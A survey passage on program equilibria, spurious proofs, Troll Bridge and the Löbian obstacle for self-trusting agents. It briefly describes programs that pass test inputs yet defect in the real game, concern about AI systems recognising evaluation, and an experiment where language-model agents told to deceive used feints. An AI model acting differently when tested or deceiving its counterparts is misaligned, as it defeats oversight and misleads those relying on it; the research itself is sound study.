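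PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. The two programs cooperate if PrudentBot instead accepts a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, for some θ no greater than 1 − ε.

Oesterheld told Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, that researchers usually leave "robustness" as an intuitive idea. It is unclear, for example, how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. He also recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. The winner, as he remembered it, contained the words but defected anyway.

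### Three or more players

With three players, a program that runs both of the others starts two new runs whenever it doesn't stop at once, and each of those may start two more. It halts if it stops at once or if both of its simulations halt, so its probability of halting, h, satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below 1/2, h is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), which is only 1/9 when ε = 0.1. The same problem arises with two players if grounded FairBot's opponent runs it twice to estimate its behaviour better.

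A program can avoid this by running one other player, chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everybody. But in some games a player must know who defected first. If player 2 defects in a simulation, she may only be responding to a defection by player 3, and punishing her would then be a mistake.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proposes a program that sets the depth of its simulations before starting them. The program takes an infinite list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as an extra input.

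1. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is its round in an imaginary repeated game.
2. If T is 0, it acts at once.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, in each earlier round. Removing one number from the front of the list puts a program that counts in this way one round earlier.
4. It chooses its move by applying a strategy for the repeated game to the history of simulated moves.

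Every simulation takes place in an earlier round, so the nesting is at most T deep and the programs halt. A simulated program can't determine whether more rounds follow, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. For small ε, the expected running time is infinite because programs repeat the same simulations many times. It becomes finite if they store and reuse the results.

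### What shared randomness adds

If all the programs receive the same list, they are all in the same round and see the same history, so if one defects before the last round, all of them see it in later rounds. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain any average payoffs the players could reach together, provided each player gets strictly more than her minimax payoff, the lowest to which the others can hold her. The minimax payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 1. The players can also use the shared numbers to coordinate. For example, the two friends who want only to eat together can choose North half the time and South half the time, and still always meet.

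Without a shared list, each program draws its own round, and some outcomes are no longer equilibria. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects gets 14 and leaves those who cooperate with nothing, though at most two defectors get anything. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. The threat that two pirates will hire lawyers sustains cooperation when the programs share a list.

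Now suppose the lists are separate, and pirate 1's program defects if a certain number on its list is below 3/4. He chooses a number too far along the list for the others' programs to remove. When pirate 2 simulates him using her own list, she therefore sees him defect in every round or in none. Each of the other pirates detects the defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, in which case he gets 9. Otherwise he gets 14 when he defects and 10 when he cooperates. He averages 10.75, more than the 10 he gets from cooperating. If they respond by defecting instead, he averages about 10.66.

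Cooper and colleagues show that, apart from borderline cases, these programs can sustain an outcome exactly when no player can profit from this kind of deviation. The player departs from her intended strategy with probability q, and each of the others independently switches to a punishment with probability q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player then cooperates with probability 1 − q and the deviator earns 2 − q on average, so the programs can sustain cooperation.

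The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case because each player's payoff here is the sum of two separate contributions, 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the player herself defects. Her average payoff therefore does not depend on whether the punishment coincides with her defection. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in all games whose payoffs split up this way, programs without shared randomness can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, again provided each player gets strictly more than her minimax payoff.

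### Running a program twice

Programs can sometimes do better if they don't all draw their rounds in the same way. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3, which she can keep or send to player 2. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Both players are better off if she sends the money and he returns $4 than if she keeps it.

If player 2 is greedy with probability q and player 1 detects this with probability q, player 2 earns (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average. At q = 1/4 this is 2.25, more than the 2 he gets from being fair. Suppose instead that player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone, and player 1 runs it twice with fresh random numbers, sending the money only if it is fair both times. Player 2 then earns (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) on average, which is never more than 2, so fairness is a best response.

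Even so, without shared randomness, the pirates can't cooperate fully using simulation-based programs, meaning programs that use their opponents' code only by running it. (Cooper and colleagues also exclude programs that punish others by refusing to halt.) The depth of a program's simulations acts as its round, and it can detect a deviation only if the deviation begins in an earlier round. To deter pirate 1 from defecting in his latest rounds, pirate 2 must be in a still later round at least 3/4 of the time. To deter pirate 2 in turn, pirate 1 must be in a later round than that at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts those rounds being his latest. Programs that compare source code can sustain full cooperation here, so relying on simulation rules out some equilibria, though it also avoids depending on how a program is written.

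### Seeing only part of the program

A player may not be able to run or read an opponent's whole program. Duclaux and colleagues describe a type of game, which Oesterheld and colleagues studied in 2023, where each program receives only a number that measures how similar the two programs are.

In a simple case, both programs see the same signal, "similar" or "different", and each cooperates only on "similar". Two copies look similar 90% of the time, so each player earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 on average. A player who instead submits a program that always defects earns 1 + 2s on average, where s is the probability that it looks similar to the other player's program. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if s is at most 0.45 for every program that always defects. But if the signal compares the programs' text, replacing a single word may turn a cooperator into a defector that looks almost identical.

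Duclaux and colleagues formalize the problem with a model in which players choose from a finite set of programs. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a probability distribution over that set. The opponent's actual program determines the belief, but different programs may produce the same one. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, some other program looks the same to her opponent and takes that action when it receives that belief.

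If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the Nash equilibria without randomisation of the original game.

1. Suppose two programs form a program equilibrium but their moves are not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Then one player would do better with some other move, given what her opponent does.
2. She can submit a program that looks the same to her opponent and makes the better move.
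3. Her opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so its move doesn't change, and she gains. The original programs were therefore not an equilibrium.
4. Conversely, if two moves form a Nash equilibrium, programs that always make those moves form a program equilibrium.

Mutual defection is then the only outcome left in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two friends can still meet at North or at South, because neither outcome depends on reading code.

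Duclaux and colleagues apply this to testing. If one player sees only how the other's program behaves on certain test inputs, the other can submit a program that cooperates on all of them and defects on the input it receives in the real game. They raise the same concern about AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated. Grounded FairBot avoids the problem because it simulates the opponent on exactly the input that the opponent receives in the real game.

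The theorem doesn't imply that more information always helps. Duclaux and colleagues adapt DupocBot to uncertain beliefs by having it cooperate if it assigns enough probability to programs it can prove will cooperate. Suppose the required probability is 0.8, and it assigns 0.85 to such programs and 0.15 to DefectBot. It then cooperates, and earns 0 if its opponent is DefectBot. In their computer experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency did lead to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in populations where more successful programs became more common. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether this holds in general.

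### Programs with continuous settings

Todorov and colleagues replace source code with numbers that each player can adjust gradually. In their simplest model, player 1 chooses a number θ₁ between −B and B, player 2 chooses θ₂ from the same range, and player 1 cooperates with probability

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Player 2's probability has the same form with the two numbers swapped. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number. Each player keeps adjusting her number in the direction that raises her own payoff.

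Player 1's payoff is 1 + 2p₂ − p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the players' probabilities of cooperating. When θ₁ and θ₂ are near zero, a small increase in θ₁ raises p₁ by a quarter of that increase, and raises p₂ by γ times as much as p₁. Player 1 gains from this if 2γ > 1, so cooperation starts to grow when γ is above 1/2. The same threshold applies to grounded FairBot. When its opponent becomes slightly more likely to cooperate, its own probability of cooperating rises by 1 − ε times as much, and the opponent gains if that factor is above 1/2.

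Todorov and colleagues derive a threshold of this kind for other symmetric games with two actions. In their simulations of four games, averaged over 20 runs, the change to cooperation occurred near the predicted values. The simulations check the model's mathematics but don't test whether real learning systems resemble it.

Cooperation learned this way need not be an equilibrium. With B = 5 and γ = 0.6, players who start at the same number near zero climb to 5, where each earns almost 2. But a player who switched straight to −5 would earn about 2.64, because the other would still cooperate 88% of the time. Small adjustments never reveal this gain, so Todorov and colleagues separately check whether a player could gain by moving to any other number in the range.

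They also tested neural networks that learned the coupling along with the players' numbers. Networks that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached cooperation, while those that started with no dependence on either number didn't reliably do so. In every version, the model's rules determine how behaviour can depend on the other player's number. A player can't submit the equivalent of DefectBot, which ignores its opponent, so part of the mutual dependence that makes cooperation possible is built into the model.

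### Language models as players

Language models can now write and read programs, so they can play program games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read strategies. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To prevent models from relying on descriptive names, they also used versions without comments or the original class names, and versions with every name scrambled.

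| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning in steps | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning in steps | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

A coin toss would score 50%. Scrambling the names lowered the better scores only a little, which suggests that the models with those scores were following the code's logic. Programs that use randomness were harder to predict. The models were all available by 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how later models would do. The test is also easier than a program game in one important way, because the opponent is always the same simple program and the model doesn't have to work out how two programs respond to each other.

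In a second experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played a ten-round game. The programs could read each other's code, and before writing a new program, each agent saw its opponent's previous one and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran ten matches for each pairing, in both the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid.

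The agents told to deceive attempted exploitation most often, and only they used feints, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive relied heavily on countermeasures and did most of the direct imitation.

Such experiments can show which programs a particular kind of player finds, and whether it can read code well enough for the theory to apply. They can't establish that a pair of programs is an equilibrium, because that is a claim about every program either player could have submitted, including those no model wrote. A failure to cooperate doesn't refute the theorems either, because they prove that cooperative equilibria exist, not that learning will find them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other didn't reach cooperative equilibria.

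It is also hard to tell whether reading code caused the cooperation in these matches. The agents met for ten stages of ten rounds each, and players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other's past moves without seeing any code. Running the same matches with the code hidden would help separate the two explanations.

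## Valuing the actions one will not take

A program that can predict others by reading their code can also read its own, and may be able to work out what it will do. To choose well, it still has to compare that action with the alternatives, which means determining what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. In *Embedded Agency*'s version, the agent knows its own code and the code of the universe, which is a program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof that "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", for some x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

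One would expect the search to fail. But let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves φ. The agent then finds a proof of the kind it is looking for and takes $5.
2. The universe pays $5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. The agent doesn't take $10. In logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so the second half of φ is true as well.
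4. PA can verify all this from the code, so it proves □φ → φ.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. If the agent searches for long enough, it therefore takes $5.

The sentence PA proves, "If the agent takes $10, it gets $0", is true, but only because the agent doesn't take $10. "If the agent takes $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof spurious. The mistake is to treat such a sentence as a prediction of what would happen if the agent took $10. More reasoning doesn't correct this mistake, because the agent's own choice makes the sentence true.

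### Conditioning on an impossible action

A classical Bayesian agent that knows its own code is certain of its own action. If it is certain that it will take $5, its expected payoff from taking $10 is undefined under evidential evaluation, because calculating it requires dividing by the probability of taking $10, which is zero.

A little uncertainty gives every action a nonzero probability, but the agent can still value actions badly. Suppose the agent would take $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent loses the money 70% of the time. Taking $10 is then worth $3 on average, so the agent takes $5. Its estimate stays correct because damage is still the only thing that could make it take $10. Embedded Bayesian agents can go wrong in a similar way if an unusual action is mainly evidence that they are in the universe where everything happens at random.

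### Searching in a fixed order

The agent in the five-and-ten problem was biased because it looked only for reasons to take $5. A fairer agent would accept the first proof it found about what both actions pay, and take the action that pays more. If it tries short proofs first, it takes $10, since there is a very short proof that taking either bill pays its face value.

This works only when the honest proof is shorter. Suppose the universe does a very long calculation before paying out on the $10 bill. An honest proof has to follow that calculation, but a misleading proof only has to show that the agent never takes the bill.

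Letting someone else search for the proofs is even more dangerous. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and acts on it if it shows some action to be best. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to.) According to a comment in *a model of udt with a malicious proof searcher*, a supplier that ignores natural proofs and looks only for a particular misleading one will find it. Löb's theorem guarantees that this proof exists because the agent would act on it. The proof is valid, so checking its validity does not protect the agent.

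### Doing what one has proved one won't do

Another repair, called the chicken rule, prevents the agent from proving what it will do. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take $10, and takes $10 at once if it finds one. It does the same for $5. The rule relies on a distinction that *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* draws between proving "the agent takes $5" and taking $5.

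If PA proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because finding it would make the agent do the opposite. PA then doesn't prove the misleading conditional that if the agent takes $10, it gets $0. PA does prove that if the agent takes $10, it gets $10, and the two conditionals together would prove that the agent doesn't take $10. The agent therefore compares the bills correctly and takes $10. Someone who assumes that PA is consistent can predict this, but the agent can't, because PA doesn't prove its own consistency.

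### Exploring at random

An agent that faces many similar choices can occasionally take each action at random and learn its value. It mustn't be able to tell when it is about to act at random, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the ordinary ones. *Embedded Agency* suggests a rule that makes the agent switch to a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

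By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it takes an action nobody expected, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action regularly. In one example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might benefit her, since the interviewer can't foresee it. But if she were disposed to steal, the interviewer would see this and not hire her.

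The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee the agent's usual choice but not its random ones. An agent that usually takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000, and $1,001,000 when it explores by taking both. So taking both becomes its usual choice, the predictor leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. When it explores by taking only the closed box, it gets nothing, so it doesn't switch back.

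### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, whose results he credits mostly to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that the chicken rule does not solve. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays away. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the bad reason is that PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

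1. Suppose PA proves X, but the agent crosses anyway.
2. PA also proves that staying away pays 0. So the agent can have crossed only because PA proved that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. Together with X, this means PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also prove from the agent's code that it does, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10, as X says.
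5. So PA proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem it proves X, and the agent stays away.

Not crossing the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that PA is consistent. But it is strange that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

An agent that weighs risks can also fail to cross. Suppose it gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and normally maximises expected utility. The chicken rule makes one exception, which is that the agent crosses if its probability of crossing is zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that exception. If the agent could prove X, crossing would have an expected payoff of −10, so only the exception could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. A proof of X would again make X true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove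 X, and it stays away.

The agent refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion is. If the loss were only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it thought an explosion was more than 99.99999% likely.

Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts it as a bad reason for crossing. Demski argues that the troll should count it, because exploring resembles the chicken rule, except that chance triggers the unusual action instead of a proof. The agent can then show that if it had proved crossing to be bad, it would cross only by exploring or by the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge in either case. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Demski states, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on it may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the argument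 and stop. An agent that learns only from rewards avoids this problem if it starts out optimistic enough to cross, because it never considers the proof.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its own logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Demski replies with a chess example. If a player assumes that she would have to be mad to make a certain move, she may reject a good move that seems mad only because she always rejects it. She has to work out the move's consequences before she can call it mad. This reply is persuasive for chess, where the opponent's response doesn't depend on why she moved, but in Troll Bridge the payoff does depend on why the agent crosses. Demski grants that the problem may be too hard.

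Giving up the chicken rule isn't an easy way out, since the misleading proofs it prevents are much more common than trolls.

### Treating the action as a free variable

The agent can also leave its own code out of the comparison. It treats the universe as a function U(a), where a stands for any action, and works out U(5) = 5 and U(10) = 10. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent will take $10, so it involves no false premise and no division by zero. The one-query agents that consult a reflective oracle already work this way.

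This repair also lets the agent cross the bridge in the Troll Bridge problem. If the agent assigns probability p to PA being inconsistent, and thinks crossing has no effect on whether PA is consistent, then crossing is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p, so it crosses whenever p is below 1/2. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) calls this an easy solution, available to any decision theory with its own notion of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

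*Embedded Agency* points out that the main difficulty in finding the right function is dividing the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole. The division is obvious in the five-and-ten problem, but for two copies of the one-query agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome depended on whether the modeller replaced one copy's action or both. If the interviewer reads the guard's code, replacing only the guard's action leaves the honest code in place, and theft looks profitable again. For agents that merely resemble each other, nobody has a precise rule for how much should change.

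### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

The chicken rule stops an agent from being certain what it will do. Some philosophers go further and hold that people shouldn't assign any probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Isaac Levi's slogan for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), calls this view the strong thesis, in contrast to the weak thesis, which rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1.

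Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977 with an argument about bets. Suppose someone choosing between the $5 bill and the $10 bill can also bet that she will take the $5. If the bet costs $12 and pays $18, she should accept it and take the $5, for a total of $11. If it costs $4 and pays $6, the odds are the same, but she would end up with only $7 by taking the $5, so she should decline the bet and take the $10. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on the gain, not the odds. If probabilities are the odds at which one would bet, she has no probability for taking the $5. Rabinowicz objects that she should accept the first bet only if she is sure that she would then take the $5, which the weak thesis rules out.

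Levi's own argument assumes that an action she is certain not to take isn't an option for her.

1. Offer her a bet that pays $1 if she takes the $10. She should accept at any price up to $1, because she can take the $10 and make sure that she wins.
2. If her probabilities match her betting odds, she is therefore certain to take the $10.
3. Taking the $5 is then not an option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so only the best actions are ever available, and principles of rational choice have nothing to exclude.

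To avoid this conclusion, Levi denies that she should have probabilities for her options. Rabinowicz replies that a person can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. For example, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if she might fail to change lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that a person who controls both the bet and the action can't have such doubts, and that if she doesn't control the action, she isn't deliberating about it.

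Rabinowicz and Levi are closer than this exchange suggests. Rabinowicz concedes that the odds at which an agent would bet on her own options don't measure her beliefs about them, and concludes that beliefs and betting odds can differ. Levi concedes that the agent can have such beliefs without contradicting herself, but thinks they are useless if she can't use them to calculate expected payoffs.

Rabinowicz suggests that act probabilities could at least save a deliberator effort, since she needn't think hard about unattractive options she is unlikely to choose. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives them a larger role and illustrates it with a problem from Andy Egan. You can shoot at a king, which is worth 10 if you hit him and −10 if you miss, or refrain, which is worth 0. You will miss if you have a certain brain lesion, and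 30% of people like you have it. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it.

At first, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, so your inclination to shoot is evidence that you would miss. Joyce, a causal decision theorist, argues that you should consider this evidence before acting. As you lean towards shooting, your probability of having the lesion rises and shooting looks worse. If you then lean away, shooting looks better again. Your beliefs settle when you give the lesion probability 1/2 and both options are worth 0. If you keep the 70% and 10% fixed, your probability of shooting is then 0.4. Joyce holds that you may then rationally shoot or not.

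The strong thesis also affects players who resemble each other. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a player thinks there is a 90% chance of a match whichever action she chooses, and a 60% chance that her twin will cooperate. The probability x that she assigns to her own cooperation must then satisfy 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.6, so x = 0.625. She can't assign a probability to her twin's move without assigning one to her own. For this reason Levi denies that Newcomb's problem, as usually described, is a proper decision problem.

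Evidential evaluation needs only the probabilities of outcomes given actions, and Rabinowicz points out that an agent could have these without assigning probabilities to the actions themselves. Liu and Price (2019) note in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Frank Ramsey held the same view in 1929. This would remove the division by zero from the five-and-ten problem, because P(payoff | takes $10) would no longer be defined as a ratio. But it wouldn't determine the value of that probability. An agent certain that it will take $5 could still consistently believe that taking $10 would pay nothing.

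Liu and Price think the dispute is largely about words. Ramsey treats a person's attitude to her current options as an intention, while Joyce treats it as a special kind of belief that makes itself true. Both agree that she may set aside evidence about what she is likely to do. Alan Hájek argues in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) that the probabilities a person gives to her own current options may have many theoretical uses. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines neuroscientists who control your thoughts through a chip and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk from what they tell you, without having decided to go.

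Levi and Ramsey both limit the ban to the choice at hand. A person may assign probabilities to what she will do next week, just as she would to what somebody else will do. Ramsey's example is someone who wonders whether she will be able to keep something up.

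## Relying on one's own later reasoning

An agent that will act again tomorrow, or that builds a successor, has to treat its later self much like another agent. It usually can't predict each of that later self's actions, because foreseeing everything a smarter successor would do requires being as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection is reliable reasoning about a successor under this limit.

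The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but, as *Vingean reflection* points out, they knew how it searched through possible continuations and could conclude that it was trying to win. The standard framework leaves no room for such a conclusion, because a player who reasons backwards from the end of a game must settle every later move before she can value the first. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) add, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, that AIXI assumes its later self will maximise expected utility. They study agents that have to prove such claims. They don't expect real agents to act only on proofs, but in 2015 they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

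### Approving a copy

Suppose a robot looks after a greenhouse. Each day it takes an action only if it finds a proof in PA that the action is safe. Otherwise it does nothing, which is also safe. One evening it must decide whether to leave its program running overnight or switch itself off. Switching off is provably safe. For staying on, the natural argument is this:

1. Tomorrow the program will either do nothing or take some action b for which PA proves "b is safe". PA can verify this from the code.
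2. If the program does nothing, no harm follows.
3. If it takes b, then b is safe, because PA proves that it is.
4. So leaving the program running is safe.

Step 3 needs the sentence □(b is safe) → (b is safe) for every action b that the program might take. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only for actions that it already proves safe. The robot would therefore have to prove tonight that every action open to it tomorrow is safe, including the dangerous ones that tomorrow's search is meant to exclude. It can't prove this, so it switches itself off. Adding the missing sentences as axioms doesn't help if the robot and its copy both use the enlarged theory, because a theory that proves □φ → φ about its own proofs, for every φ, also proves every φ, including 0 = 1.

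This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. The robot's designers may have approved its program by the same four steps. They could take step 3 because they believe that whatever PA proves is true, a belief PA itself can't prove. The robot could still approve its copy by working out exactly what the copy will do, but then it would have to do tonight all the thinking the copy would do tomorrow.

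The robot faces this obstacle even if it plans no change to itself, because leaving its code alone is also a choice that needs a proof. *Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop, calls the result the "AI suicide problem".

Fallenstein and Soares consider a less drastic design. Their agent has a fallback action and a component that suggests alternatives. It accepts a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. This agent needn't switch itself off, but it still can't use the general argument to approve a successor of the same design. If both used the same theory and that theory supported the argument, it would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, so the fallback would be the worst possible policy.

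### Theories that run out

Löb's theorem restricts what a theory can prove about its own proofs, so one way to avoid the restriction is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. A robot that uses T₁ can complete step 3 for a successor that uses T₀. All these theories are consistent under an assumption about very large infinite sets that set theorists commonly use to prove ZFC consistent.

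A robot that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor with T₉₉, which can approve one with T₉₈, and so on for 100 generations. The last robot uses T₀ and can't approve anything by this argument. Since staying on overnight also uses up a level, the greenhouse robot would switch itself off after 100 days. Its designers can start with a higher number, but they have to choose it in advance.

Each successor can also prove fewer things than the one before, although people usually want successors to reason better. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* makes the general point that an agent modelling its successor's decisions naively can't rule out a bad one unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent than itself. Fallenstein and Soares give an example with seven levels. They don't find the method satisfactory, but hope it will lead to better ones.

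### The procrastination paradox

The levels never run out if they go up instead of down, so that Tₙ contains the axioms "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". One such construction, called Marcello's waterfall after Marcello Herreshoff, gives an agent an endless sequence of successors it can approve. An example from Fallenstein and Soares shows its weakness.

An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its successor faces the same choice the next day.

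1. If the agent waits, its successor will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed even if the successor waits too.
2. In the first case the button gets pressed. In the second it also gets pressed, because whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent may wait.

Every successor reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Consistency is too weak a requirement to prevent it, because the theories can all be consistent even though each proves the false statement that the button will get pressed.

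An agent that uses ZFC throughout can't take step 2, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring back the paradox. Replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough by itself to avoid this, since they report almost the same paradox in one probabilistic system.

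### Trusting a limited class of statements

Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite increasing sequence of theories that prove only true statements. In this sequence, Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" only for sentences φ of the form "for every number m, ψ(m)", where a program can check ψ(m) for each m. One such sentence is "for every m, the robot has harmed nobody by day m".

These statements are easier to trust because a false one has a definite counterexample. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false one, it could also verify the counterexample by calculation, and would contradict itself. So Tₙ only has to prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is much less than proving that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

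"The button will get pressed some day" doesn't have this form, since no single day refutes it. The agent therefore can't rely on its successor's proof, so it presses the button now. If the button had to be pressed by day 10, the agent could wait, because a program can check whether anyone has pressed it by then, and waiting on day 10 would provably miss the deadline.

Discounting gives many other goals the required form. Suppose each step is worth at most 1 and counts 0.9 times as much as the step before. Everything after the first 50 steps can then add only about 0.05 to a total of at most 10. If a plan is worse than the fallback, one can tell from a long enough finite stretch, even assuming the remaining steps go as well as possible. But an agent with an open-ended goal and neither a deadline nor a discount rate can't leave the goal to its successors, even when waiting would be sensible.

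Model polymorphism lets the agent keep a single theory that refers to an unspecified number κ. Roughly, if the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is above 0, the agent may conclude the same statement about κ − 1. The greenhouse robot can then prove that staying on is safe for κ days. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, tomorrow's copy will act only if it has a proof that its action is safe for κ days, so tonight the robot may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 days. Together with tonight's wait, that makes κ days. The same argument fails for the button, because "the button will get pressed within 0 days" is false unless the agent presses it now.

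Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to implement a principle that supports this kind of reasoning. According to the workshop notes, Yudkowsky objected that the agent trusts its later self only because that self is later. The theory's text stays the same, but its guarantee still shrinks one day at a time.

### Copies and notebooks

The notes test these methods on two problems where the reasoning to be trusted need not come later or is already in the past. In the imitation problem, an agent facing a hard decision sees a copy of itself choose action a in the same situation. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it could save a lot of work by choosing a too. But a waterfall agent trusts only successors that use the next theory, and a polymorphic agent trusts its copy only about later decisions.

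A commenter objects that the agent shouldn't imitate its copy, because a perfect predictor could tell the agent that it is about to take action a. The agent would then infer that a must be safe and take it, whatever a was, without anyone having checked it. The notes address this by requiring that the copy reached its decision without imitating anyone, which ensures that someone checked the action.

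In the notebook problem, an agent proves a difficult statement φ, writes φ in a notebook because its memory is nearly full, and reads the entry a week later. It can infer □φ, that it once had a proof of φ, but by Löb's theorem it can't in general infer φ. Copying out the whole proof would help, but would require a larger notebook and a second check. Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should instead act on □φ, □□φ and so on as it would on φ, without adding φ to its beliefs. This solves the notebook problem but not the imitation problem, because the agent can prove only that its copy proved the safety statement with an unknown number of boxes in front.

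### Agents that maximise expected utility

An agent could also approve its successors by weighing their likely results. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as "tiling" if an agent that has them has no reason to change them later. Causal evaluation doesn't tile in Newcomb's problem, because a causal agent that could rewrite itself before the prediction would do so to take only the closed box. The paper sketches positive tiling results for two versions of updateless decision theory.

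The first version chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, any plan that includes a self-modification has an equally good counterpart without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. However, because a single calculation fixes all the later actions, the agent has no later reasoning to trust, and the result doesn't respect the Vingean principle.

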